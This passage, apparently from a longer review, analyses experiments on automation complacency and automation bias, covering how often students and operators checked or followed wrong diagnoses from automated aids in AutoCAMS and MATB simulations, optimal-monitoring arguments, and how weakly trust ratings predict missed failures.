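The researchers also used a longer list of relevant readings, which includes the necessary ones and others that help with the check. Bahner and colleagues' students opened an average of about 60% of the relevant readings. In a later experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues used both lists. Students with an aid opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share stayed about the same over three 40-minute blocks. The share of relevant readings fell, but the students may have learned which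 readings they needed rather than grown careless. The 60% and the 93.5% come from different lists, so we can't use them to tell which students were more careful.

Many checks could be incomplete even with an average of 93.5%. If every fault needed three readings and each incomplete check left out one of them, that average would mean about one check in five was incomplete. This matters because the reading a student leaves out may be the one that contradicts the diagnosis.

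The score also excludes anything the student looked at before the alarm, even a reading from a few seconds earlier that the student still remembers.

The first experiment to use the score, run by the Berlin group, had 24 participants, some of whom had encountered wrong diagnoses in training. About 21% followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which would be five people. Those who did had generally checked the aid's diagnoses less thoroughly than the others.

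Bahner and colleagues found the same pattern in the missed-alarm experiment. Over the first nine faults, when every diagnosis was correct, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, while those who later caught it opened 89%. The researchers measured this before the wrong diagnosis appeared, so believing it can't have caused the low scores. The scores may partly reflect ability or motivation, though, because a student who understands the plant well may both check more and recognise a contradiction more easily.

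The students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not look around the plant less than the others between alarms or miss more of the unannounced faults. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent, but with 23 students they could have detected only a strong link.

### The same fault with and without an aid

A count of commission errors alone does not show that the aid caused them, because some people would have misdiagnosed the fault without it. To account for this, Manzey and colleagues divided their 56 students into four groups of 14, one of which worked by hand. Each of the other three groups had a different version of the aid.

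All four groups worked by hand in the first and last of five blocks. In the middle three, the aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults and then misdiagnosed the 19th. The researchers had told students with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had warned them to check its diagnoses.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis (95% confidence interval roughly 29% to 58%). The 14 students without an aid heard the alarm for the same fault but saw no diagnosis, and only one of them got it wrong. If the aids had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time by an exact test. The fault was therefore not especially hard to diagnose, and most of the students who followed the aid would probably have found the right answer without it.

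Loss of skill is an unlikely explanation. When students who had used an aid went back to working by hand in the last block, they diagnosed about as many faults correctly as in the first block, and did so faster. They still knew how to find faults, but many didn't use that knowledge effectively when the aid gave an answer.

Even so, the aids prevented more wrong repairs than they caused. Students with an aid chose the right repair first for nearly every fault that it diagnosed correctly, while students working by hand chose the wrong one about 9% of the time. If *r* is the aid's reliability and 43% of its wrong diagnoses lead to a wrong repair, the overall share of wrong repairs is (1 − *r*) × 43%, which is below 9% when *r* is above about 79%. This estimate assumes that people would keep following 43% of wrong diagnoses from an aid that was often wrong, but they would probably soon learn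 to distrust it. It also treats all wrong repairs as equally harmful.

### Looking without taking in

According to Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who made these errors had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so incomplete checking can explain only the other seven errors. In the missed-alarm experiment, by contrast, about 80% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely.

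Manzey and colleagues then compared how long students spent on each reading. While the diagnoses were correct, students who would later catch the wrong one spent about as long as those who would follow it. When the wrong diagnosis came, those who caught it slowed down considerably, while those who followed it kept their usual pace.

Hurrying did not necessarily cause the students' errors. A student who notices that a reading doesn't fit will naturally study it for longer, so the extra time may be a result of noticing the contradiction. The students who kept their usual pace seem not to have noticed anything odd, since they would presumably have taken longer too if they had seen the contradiction and struggled over which source to believe.

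The researchers tested this more directly in the experiment with 88 students, 11 of whom followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Reichenbach and colleagues reported this experiment in a 2010 proceedings paper, and Manzey and colleagues reported it again in 2012 as the second of their two experiments. Both papers report 65 men and 23 women, the same number of errors in each group and the same test statistics, so the experiment should count only once.

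As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped. The student then had to report what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers compared the answers with the log of mouse clicks and divided the 11 errors as follows:

| What happened | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
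| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction, and still followed the aid | 1 |

Manzey and colleagues compare the four errors in the middle row to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something and fail to see it. Three of these students said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it should have been if the aid was right, when it had been much lower. They had apparently checked the flow without taking in the reading, and reported the value they expected.

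The students' memory could also have changed after they saw the reading. A student might see a low flow, not realise what it meant, accept the diagnosis, and a minute later remember the flow as normal because that fits the decision. The student would still have failed to use the evidence, but because of a problem with understanding or memory rather than perception.

Of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked, which makes the four students who missed it look unusual. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because students who have just discovered a contradiction have a good reason to remember it. A better comparison would be with students who had checked and accepted a correct diagnosis. If many of them also couldn't say what the readings had shown, poor recall would be normal after a routine check and would do little to explain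 why people make errors.

Only one of the 11 students knowingly sided with the aid against the readings, and he could not give a clear reason. This is the behaviour that "bias" most naturally suggests, and it seems to have been rare in AutoCAMS. It would not always be foolish. Suppose an operator believes that the aid is wrong 5% of the time and that they misread values equally often. If a reading contradicts the diagnosis, the aid and the operator are equally likely to be wrong, so it is sensible to look again. If a second look gives the same result and the two looks are independent, the chance that the aid is wrong rises to 95%. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis in the 56-student experiment slowed down at this point and may have been rechecking.

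In the missed-alarm experiment and the experiments with 56 and 88 students, a total of 46 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and about 19 of them had opened all the data they needed. The exact proportion is uncertain. Reichenbach and colleagues report up to 50% in their group's earlier studies, while the 2012 count for the 56 students is 11 of 18, or 61%. On either figure, requiring operators to open certain screens before acting would have prevented only some of the errors, and it might even encourage people to click through the screens without thinking.

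### Aids that do more of the work

In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven of 14 when it also listed the steps to take, and five of 14 when it carried out those steps itself. The researchers had expected more errors from students whose aid did more for them, but there is no sign of that increase. Even so, groups of 14 are too small to show that the type of aid makes no difference.

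The type of aid did affect how students checked the diagnosis. Students with the most automated aid took 20.9 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order, compared with about 28 seconds for students with either of the other aids. Every aid displayed the same diagnosis, so these students seem to have accepted it more readily.

The students also checked less when checking took more work. Across all three aids, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults that needed only two readings, 93.1% for those that needed three or four, and 91.1% for those that also required interventions. The type of aid mattered only for the faults that required interventions. Students with the most automated aid usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions, without which they could not rule out the other possible fault. This aid operated the controls for them during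 repairs, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students carried over the habit of leaving the controls alone.

The type of aid mattered more in Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) experiment with pilots, which Manzey and colleagues describe, than it did in AutoCAMS. One aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. When the aids were wrong, both made performance worse than having no aid, and the one that recommended an action did more harm. The results may differ because each diagnosis in AutoCAMS corresponds to a particular repair order, so a student who believes the diagnosis has already chosen the repair, whether or not the aid names it. A pilot who only receives a report about ice still has to think about how to respond, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as the report implies.

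An earlier experiment with a version of the same plant even found an advantage for the most automated aid. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared a computerised guide to finding faults, an aid that gave a diagnosis and advice, and an aid that carried out the recovery itself unless the operator vetoed it. The support failed completely in 10% of trials. These trials tested how well operators could diagnose a fault when they lost the aid, not whether they would follow wrong advice.

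Operators took longer to identify faults in these trials, and the delay was greater for those who had been getting advice than for those whose aid carried out the recovery. Lorenz and colleagues found that, while the aid was working properly, operators with the most automated version had used the time it saved them to examine the faults. They concluded that automating more of the work can help people understand a fault if the display makes the relevant information easy to find.

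Manzey and colleagues point out two problems with this result. Operators improved a great deal with practice, which makes the conditions hard to compare, and those with the most automated aid had a fixed period in which to veto the repair before it began. Agreeing would not start the repair sooner, so they had little reason not to check the readings. In the 56-student experiment, participants could confirm the diagnosis whenever they liked, and those with the most automated aid confirmed it sooner. The two experiments would be consistent if people check more when they have to wait anyway. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same aid and varying only the length of the wait.

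### Tired operators checked more

The Berlin group thought lack of sleep might make people rely more on the aid, because tired operators in earlier studies had looked at less information. In 2011 they published an experiment in which 32 engineering students worked with AutoCAMS twice, a week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half the students had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, and half had one that also carried out the repair.

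The aid was right throughout the first session and gave one wrong diagnosis near the end of the second. Seven of the 16 students whose second session was by day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 whose second session was at night. By an exact test, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time if tiredness had no effect.

The students also checked more thoroughly at night. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and spent 22.7 seconds on a check, compared with 19.6 by day. This comparison is stronger than the one between error rates because each student worked both by day and at night, and because it covers many correct diagnoses rather than a single wrong one.

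The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and took more care to compensate. Students rated the night session as more effortful, and they became slower to click the connection symbol as the night went on. They may have given less attention to a minor task to protect the one they considered most important. Checking may also have helped them stay awake in a session with long quiet periods.

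These were paid volunteers who knew that researchers were studying them, and a single night without sleep is unusual enough that it can prompt extra effort. Someone on a fourth consecutive night shift may lack the motivation or energy to compensate. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that tired operators are generally safer. It does show that rested people do not always check an aid properly, even when they are able to.

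Among the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, incomplete checking explains the errors better than it did in the 56-student experiment. The seven who followed the diagnosis checked less as the session went on. They opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings over the whole session, but 61.5% at the wrong diagnosis. All nine who caught the error had opened every necessary reading.

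### Why the rates differ so much

The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS ranges from 5% to 74%:

| Experiment and group | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment with the verification score | about 5 of 24 | 21% |
| Missed-alarm experiment, fault 14 | 17 of 23 | 74% |
| 56 students, with an aid | 18 of 42 | 43% |
| 56 students, working by hand | 1 of 14 | 7% |
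| 88 students, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 | 20% |
| 88 students, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 | 5% |
| Sleep experiment, by day | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Sleep experiment, at night | 1 of 16 | 6% |

Chance accounts for some of the spread, since one student more or less changes the rates in the smallest groups by six or seven points. But it can't account for all of it, because the 95% confidence intervals for the 74% (about 54% to 87%) and the 20% (about 11% to 34%) don't overlap.

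The length of the aid's successful record does not explain the differences either. It had no clear effect within the 88-student experiment, and comparing experiments suggests the same. In the 56-student experiment, students had seen 18 correct diagnoses, and 43% followed the wrong one. In the sleep experiment, they had seen 36 correct diagnoses over two sessions, and 44% followed the wrong one during the day. Other differences between the experiments could still hide a modest trend.

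Manzey and colleagues compare the 20% in their 88-student experiment with the 21% in the group's first experiment, but the two figures may cover different kinds of participants. The 20% covers only students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis. If the 21% is five of all 24 participants, it includes some who had seen wrong diagnoses in training. That earlier experience appears to help, so the rate among those without it may have been higher than 21%.

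Differences in training are another possible cause. Students in the 88-student experiment practised on two days and had to pass a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding, while those in the missed-alarm experiment had one day of manual practice. But students in the sleep experiment also had two days of practice and a test, and during the day they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as the groups in the 56-student experiment, who had only one day of practice.

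Across the experiments with 56, 88 and 32 students, 34 of the 102 rested students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, or one in three. This is a reasonable rough figure for a first wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS, but the separate rates differ by more than a factor of two.

The choice of fault may explain much of the remaining variation. Some wrong diagnoses are easy to refute with two readings, while others look plausible until the operator intervenes in the system. Manzey and colleagues also tested people without an aid on the same fault and showed that it was easy to diagnose by hand. Bahner and colleagues had no such group, and some of the 17 students who followed the aid at fault 14 might have chosen the wrong repair without it.

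## Whether a missed failure shows too little checking

The AutoCAMS researchers knew which readings a student needed to open, but nobody had worked out how often a sensible person doing the MATB tasks would look at the gauges. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that without such a standard, a missed failure can't show that an operator was complacent. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their objection that the term "complacency" serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real fault may be poor system design.

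A person with several tasks can't watch everything at once. Each look at the automation takes time from something else, so how often it is worth looking depends on how often the automation fails and how serious a missed failure would be. If failures are rare, the best strategy may be to look rarely. Someone following that strategy will still miss failures that come and go between looks. In a 2003 paper, Moray called people complacent only if they check less often than the optimum. He called those who check more often sceptical, and those who check at the optimal rate "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered.

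### A worked example

Suppose a gauge fault stays visible for ten seconds, as in MATB, and an operator looks at the gauge every *T* seconds and always recognises a fault. If *T* is ten or less, the operator catches every fault because at least one look falls within the ten seconds. If *T* is longer, the operator catches the fault only if it begins in the last ten seconds before a look, which has probability 10/*T*. The chance of missing it is therefore 1 − 10/*T*, or 33% with a look every 15 seconds, 50% with a look every 20 seconds and 83% with a look every minute.

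Let *c* be the cost of one look, in worse performance on the other tasks, and *L* the cost of missing a failure. If the automation fails *n* times in a ten-minute block, and *T* is at least ten, the total cost of the block is

600*c*/*T* + *nL*(1 − 10/*T*)

Each look covers the previous ten seconds, or one-sixtieth of the block, so it prevents an average loss of *nL*/60. The operator should look every ten seconds if this is more than *c*, and should not look at all if it is less. With two failures per block, as in the constant high-reliability schedule of 1993, looking is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 30 times *c*. With seven failures per block, the threshold is about nine times *c*.

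In this simple version, the best strategy is either to catch every failure or to ignore the gauges completely. An operator who missed half the failures would be making a mistake, but the omission probability would not show whether they were checking the gauges too little or too much.

Moray and Inagaki's argument works better if people look at irregular intervals, as they usually do. If looks come at random moments, *T* seconds apart on average, the chance of missing a failure is e^(−10/*T*). Extra looks then become less and less useful, because more of them fall within ten seconds of another look. The total cost is lowest when

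omission probability = 60*c*/(*nL*)

If the right-hand side is one or more, the operator should not look at all.

Suppose missing one failure is as bad as having to look at the gauges 60 times. With two failures per block, the best strategy is then to look every 14 seconds on average, which misses 50% of failures. With seven, it is to look every five seconds, which misses 14%. With one failure per block or fewer, the best strategy is to ignore the gauges. A person who missed half the failures of the more reliable program could therefore be following the best strategy.

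In the 1993 experiment, neither the participants nor the researchers knew how much would be lost by looking at the gauges or by missing a failure. Participants were told to concentrate on the other two tasks but also to catch whatever the program missed, which suggests that both losses were large.

### Did people adjust their checking?

Even without knowing the costs, we can check whether people responded to the number of failures as an optimal operator would. In the example with random looks, an optimal operator who meets six times as many failures should have a sixth of the probability of missing each one. In the 2009 experiment by Singh and colleagues, people whose program caught 87.5% of malfunctions met about two failures per block and missed 58% of them. If that was optimal, people whose program caught only 25%, and who met about 12 failures per block, should have missed about 10%,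 but they missed 41%.

Each look might disrupt tracking more when people look more often, which would make a smaller adjustment reasonable. But on the random-look formula, a 58% miss rate corresponds to a look about every 18 seconds, and 41% to one about every 11 seconds. For both looking rates to be optimal, an extra look would have to be about four times as disruptive at the faster rate. That seems a lot for a glance at four gauges, though nobody measured it.

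The 1993 results are also hard to explain as optimal behaviour. The two main groups met the same average number of failures, but people missed 67% of them under constant reliability and 18% under alternating reliability. Suppose the alternating group could not tell good blocks from bad and checked optimally for an average of 4.5 failures per block. With the same trade-off between checking and missing failures, people under constant reliability should have missed about 40% of failures if they had two per block and 12% if they had seven. That averages 26%, compared with the 67% observed.

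The constant group may have checked the right amount and the alternating group too much. However, the alternating group's extra checking did no measurable harm to its tracking or fuel management, so checking probably took fairly little attention away from those tasks. If the constant group had checked the right amount, people with two failures per block should also have missed far more than people with seven, but the researchers found no significant difference.

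A better defence is that people can only act on what they know. Participants did not see the failures they missed, so their checking may have been sensible for the more reliable program they thought they had. But another reason to check a program, especially early in a session, is to learn how often it fails, so someone who stops checking before finding out hasn't followed the best strategy.

In another paper from 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to provide the missing standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a way to assign a penalty to how people divide their attention in a multitask flight simulation when one of the tasks is automated. The strategy with the lowest penalty was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The same can happen in the example with regular looks, where the best interval is ten seconds for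 both two and seven failures per block if the penalty for a miss is more than 30 times the penalty for a look.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to existing data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. This counts against the idea that these people were just giving reliable automation the limited attention it needed. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause.

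Monitoring that improves over time would contradict complacency only if complacency is a habit that grows as people get used to the automation. If it just means checking less than a standard requires, people can start out complacent and improve. The improvement may not be general, since Singh and colleagues found in 2007 that detection of failures fell over the session when the automation's reliability was constant.

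### Where people looked

Eye tracking measures checking more directly than missed failures do. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in simulations of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes. An automated aid helped the controllers find conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower workload. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

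This makes it less likely that the controllers who missed the conflict had watched as closely as the others and were merely unlucky. But it does not show that they looked too little, because Moray and Inagaki would also expect people who look less to miss more. Even if all the controllers had followed the same optimal strategy, some would by chance have looked at the radar less during the critical period and been more likely to miss the conflict. As in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, some of the difference in looking could also be a result of detecting the conflict, if the count includes looks made after detection.

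One possible standard is how well the controllers performed without the aid. If they could find the conflict manually, the display contained enough information and they had the skill to use it. Moray and Inagaki could fairly reply that nobody should be expected to watch as closely with an aid as without one, since an aid is partly meant to save attention. But how much attention a controller can reasonably save depends on how serious a miss would be, and in air traffic control the result may be a collision.

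For example, suppose an aid fails once in 1,000 hours and the conflict it misses stays visible for two minutes. Looking once every two minutes would take 30,000 looks to catch that failure, so the checks are worthwhile if preventing a miss is worth more than 30,000 looks. At one second each, those looks take a little over eight hours of a controller's attention. Almost anyone would spend eight hours to prevent a collision, so under these assumptions even a very reliable aid is worth checking regularly. The calculation changes if those seconds come from other work that also prevents collisions.

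Looking at a display may not be enough to notice a failure on it. Duley and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation*, placed the MATB gauges on top of the tracking task, so people had the pointers in front of them while steering the target. They still missed failures. If the main drawback of checking the gauges had been looking away from the target, the overlay should have removed most of that drawback, and the best strategy would have been to check much more often.

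Even when the overlay puts both tasks in the same place, someone may have to stop thinking about the joystick for a moment to judge whether a pointer is off centre. A defender of Moray and Inagaki can therefore say that participants were still saving attention sensibly. That argument is harder to test, because an eye tracker records where people look but not how they divide their attention within that spot. The overlay could also have made the pointers harder to read by cluttering the display.

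The results of Duley and colleagues also make it difficult to infer from an omission probability how often a person checks. If a person looks every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least 10, and has a chance *d* of recognising the fault on a given look, the omission probability is 1 − 10*d*/*T*. An omission probability of 67% could come from someone who looks every 30 seconds and always recognises the fault, or from someone who looks every 15 seconds and recognises it half the time. The first person might need to look more often, while the second might benefit more from a clearer display.

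### Parasuraman and Manzey's reply

Parasuraman and Manzey accepted part of the criticism in their 2010 review. They agreed that researchers need a standard for checking, and they defined complacency as monitoring automation less often than some standard or optimum requires, with an observable effect on the system's performance. A missed failure therefore satisfies only part of the definition, and researchers also need evidence about checking itself, such as eye movements or the AutoCAMS click logs.

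The AutoCAMS verification score comes closest to meeting this requirement. But it measures whether someone checked everything necessary to be certain, and certainty is not always worth the effort. If an aid has been right 19 times out of 20, an operator who skips one reading to deal with something urgent may be making a reasonable choice. The students who skipped readings in the Berlin experiments had only minor side tasks and had been warned to check, so this defense is weaker for them than for a busy pilot.

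Parasuraman and Manzey also proposed a model that explains missed failures and automation bias through attention. It begins with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular automated system. This tendency depends on the person's attitudes and on features of the automation, such as its reliability and consistency. When other tasks compete for attention, the person may check the automation less often or look at the right information without fully processing it.

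Inattention often has no immediate consequences because the automation is usually right. In the model, each uneventful period strengthens the tendency to be inattentive, while noticing a failure weakens it. Aerossurance describes a similar case from railway work, though it didn't involve automation. In May 2015 a track team near Doncaster walked back from its work site without having the line closed to trains, and nothing happened. The team assumed it could do the same after lunch and had a near miss.

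The model fits the results of Duley and colleagues better than an account based only on how often people look. It also accounts for the AutoCAMS students who opened all the necessary readings and still did not take in the contradiction. These students are a problem for Moray and Inagaki's argument, because an operator who spends time on a reading and learns nothing from it has saved no time. Such an error may come from an ordinary limit of attention rather than carelessness, but it is not part of an optimal strategy.

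The model explains some other results less well. Competing tasks can't explain the many misses in Molloy and Parasuraman's simple visual task. If boredom caused those misses, competing tasks are only one of several reasons people miss failures. The model also has so many parts that researchers could use it to explain most results after seeing them. Its clearest prediction is that people become less attentive during a run of successes, but in the AutoCAMS experiment with 88 students, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors.

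### Why trust ratings predict misses weakly

Bailey and Scerbo found that greater trust went with poorer monitoring, as expected if people who trust a program check it less and miss more of its failures. But a person's trust rating is a poor predictor of how that person will behave.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose people's chances of missing a failure average 50% and vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each person meets only one failure, each result is either a miss or a catch, and the results have a standard deviation of 50 points. Even people's exact chances of missing the failure would correlate with these results at only 20/50, or 0.4. If trust correlated with those chances at 0.5, it would correlate with the actual misses at about 0.2. Researchers would need roughly 190 people to have a good chance of detecting that correlation, and most of these experiments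 have far fewer.

Trust is more clearly linked to where people look, which researchers can measure many times per person. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) found that operators scanned an automated task less often when they reported more performance-based trust, which is trust based on how well the automation does its job. This is consistent with trust leading people to check less.

However, people can also look less at automation they trust less. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier work by Karpinsky and colleagues in which a harder tracking task led people to look less often at the automated monitoring task and to report lower trust in it. They probably looked away because they were busy. If an experiment mixes easy and difficult conditions, the effect of task load could hide a real tendency for people who trust the automation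 more to check it less.

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, found that neither trust nor how people allocated visual attention changed over time. This is a problem for explanations in which trust steadily builds and checking steadily declines. However, other experiments, including the one by Bowden and colleagues, did find that trust rose with time on the task.

Trust may also matter more for some errors than for others. Yamani reports an experiment with four versions of an aid in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM*, a 2025 presentation on the small, highly automated aircraft that companies are developing to carry people and goods. One version was always right. The other three were 70% reliable, with one biased towards false alarms and another towards misses. All three imperfect aids reduced trust by similar amounts,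 and trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid.

False alarms did more to reduce participants' compliance with the aid's signals, while misses did more to reduce their reliance on the aid when it was silent. Changes in trust statistically accounted for some of the effect of errors on compliance, but not for the effect on reliance.

An operator who misses an automation failure is relying on the automation's silence, so these results suggest that trust ratings predict who will act on a false alarm better than they predict who will overlook a missing one. One possible reason is that silence, unlike an alarm, doesn't make people decide whether to believe it. A person busy with a fuel pump may never consider whether they trust the program monitoring the gauges. But an aid that is wrong 30% of the time gives people plenty of reasons to check the gauges when it is silent, and Yamani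 considers such error rates unrealistically high. Trust could have a different role when failures are rare.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) reported the weakest connection between trust and behaviour in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They tested 17 US Army aviators on the Army's version of MATB. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Automation was available for all four tasks, and the aviators could switch it on whenever they liked or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance fell.

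Before the trials, the aviators rated their general willingness to trust automation, and after each trial they rated their trust in this automation. Those who were more trusting in general also tended to trust this automation more. But neither rating predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts.

The kind of task mattered much more. Over the 68 trials, the aviators switched on the automation unprompted 59 times for fuel management and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for the radio and 24 times for the gauges. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. The automation's actual reliability did not significantly affect how much they used it, perhaps because five minutes is too short to tell 70% reliability from 90%.

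With 17 people, a correlation between trust and behaviour would have to be about 0.48 or higher to be statistically significant, so Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate one. They also measured whether aviators chose to use the automation, whereas participants in the 1993 experiment on missed failures had to use it and could decide only how closely to watch it. Because of a high workload, a pilot may switch on automation they don't fully trust and then watch it carefully.

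Using the automation improved the aviators' scores but did not reduce the workload they reported, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring it while it was on. The researchers recorded eye movements during the trials but did not include them in this analysis. Those recordings could show whether the aviators who trusted the automation more also checked it less.

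## The omission probabilities compared

Trust ratings are poor predictors of who will miss a failure, but the experiments also provide direct counts of misses. In some groups nobody missed the failure, and in one group four out of five people did.

The table covers only failures that the automation gave no sign of, so it leaves out false alarms and wrong diagnoses. It gives a 95% interval only where each result is one person's response to one failure. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small groups because its limits never go below 0% or above 100%.

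| Experiment and group | Tasks | Automation's reliability | Failures met before | Time allowed | People | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, first failure | Radar only | 92% | None | 90 s | 20 | 0% | 0–16% |
| 1989, second failure | Radar only | 92% | 1 | 90 s | 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| 1993, constant | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 87.5% or 56.25% | Many | 10 s | 12 | 67% | |
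| 1993, alternating | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | Many | 10 s | 12 | 18% | |
| 1993, gauges only | Gauges only | Constant or alternating | Many | 10 s | 16 | Near 0% | |
| 1993, before taking over the gauges | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 87.5% | Many | 10 s | 18 | About 65% | |
| 1993, after taking over the gauges | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 87.5% | Many | 10 s | 12 | About 38% | |
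| 1996, three tasks | Gauges, tracking, fuel | One failure per session | 0 or 1 | 10 s | 12 | 42% | 24–61% |
| 1996, gauges only | Gauges only | One failure per session | 0 or 1 | 10 s | 12 | 12% | 4–31% |
| 2007, constant | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 87.5% | Many | 10 s | 40 | 59% | |
| 2007, alternating | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | Many | 10 s | 40 | 41% | |
| 2008, first missed alarm, warned | AutoCAMS | 19 of 19 earlier faults | None | Until a reading left its range | 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
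| 2008, first missed alarm, experienced | AutoCAMS | 17 of 19 earlier faults | 2 | Until a reading left its range | 11 | 18% | 5–48% |
| 2008, second missed alarm, warned | AutoCAMS | 21 of 22 earlier faults | 1 | Until a reading left its range | 9 | 22% | 6–55% |
| 2008, second missed alarm, experienced | AutoCAMS | 19 of 22 earlier faults | 3 | Until a reading left its range | 11 | 18% | 5–48% |
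| 2009, worst program | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 25% | Many | 10 s | 40 | 41% | |
| 2009, middle program | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 50% | Many | 10 s | 40 | 54% | |
| 2009, best program | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 87.5% | Many | 10 s | 40 | 58% | |
| 2023 | Three search feeds | Two errors in 40 minutes | None, or 1 false alarm | | 73 | 66% | 54–76% |

Ten seconds is the usual limit in MATB. The numbers of people for 2008 are estimates that fit the percentages Bahner and colleagues report.

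The rates for people who took over the gauges for ten minutes come from conference papers that Morrison (1993) collected in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*. Before the takeover, the 18 participants together missed about 65% of failures. Afterwards, the two groups that could take over (12 people, if the groups were equal in size) missed about 38%. In the first block after the change, people who had never taken over missed about 70%. The benefit then shrank, although a later experiment suggested that a second period of manual work could renew it.

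The same collection describes eight experienced pilots, who missed about 45% of the program's failures. They did better than people without flight training but, like them, missed less when they monitored the gauges by hand. The pilots' miss rate by hand was about 30%.

Four groups in the table did all three MATB tasks with a program whose reliability stayed constant, at 87.5% for most of them. They were the constant groups of 1993 and 2007, the 18 people who had not yet taken over the gauges, and the group with the best program in 2009. On average, weighted by group size, they missed about 60% of failures. This is probably the most dependable figure in the table, though it applies to one task and mostly to students.

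First failures have no such typical rate. Nobody missed the first one in the radar experiment, while about two-thirds of participants did in the 2023 experiment and about four-fifths of the warned students did in AutoCAMS. The intervals for the radar and AutoCAMS groups are far apart, so chance can't explain the difference. The displays, deadlines and other tasks differed too much between the experiments to tell which of them explains it.

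### How precise the figures are

The interval for the 80% runs from 49% to 94%, so the warned students may have been about as likely to miss the first alarm as to catch it, or almost certain to miss it.

The 1996 intervals are somewhat too narrow because their calculation assumes that the 24 results came from 24 people, when 12 people provided two each. If each person's two results always matched, the second session would add no information, and the interval for the three-task group would widen from 24–61% to 19–68%. The right interval is somewhere between these two.

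The same problem is much larger in the 1993 experiment. The 12 people with constant reliability met 540 failures in the first ten blocks. If these were 540 independent results, the 67% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. But a person who rarely looks at the gauges will miss failure after failure, so that person's later misses add little to what the earlier ones showed. With so many failures, the 67% describes those 12 people well, but it is a much less precise estimate for anyone else.

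The 2007 experiment by Singh and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Their test statistic implies that people's detection rates had a standard deviation of about 21 points within each condition. Some of that spread was chance, since each person met only 12 or 27 failures. Removing the chance variation leaves a standard deviation between people of about 17 points.

The uncertainty in a group's average then depends on three numbers:

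variance of the average = (*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)/*k*

With a standard deviation between people (*s*) of 0.17, an omission probability (*p*) of 0.67, 45 failures per person (*m*) and 12 people (*k*), the 95% interval extends about 12 points either way, from 55% to 79%. Giving each person a hundred times as many failures would narrow it only to about 11 points either way. Doubling the number of people would narrow it to about eight.

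This calculation uses the spread among students in another country 14 years later, so it gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty. On the same assumptions, the 18% for the alternating group could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. The gap between the two 1993 groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

### How much competing tasks matter

Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment gives the cleanest estimate because it compared, in the same study, people who had three tasks with people who only monitored the gauges. The three-task group missed about ten of 24 failures, and the gauges-only group missed about three. The omission probability was therefore 29 percentage points higher with three tasks, or a little over three times as high.

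The odds of a miss (misses divided by catches) were 10/14 with three tasks and 3/21 with one, which gives an odds ratio of 5. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.2 to 21, even if one ignores that each person contributed two results. Competing tasks probably made misses more common, but the experiment leaves the size of the increase very uncertain.

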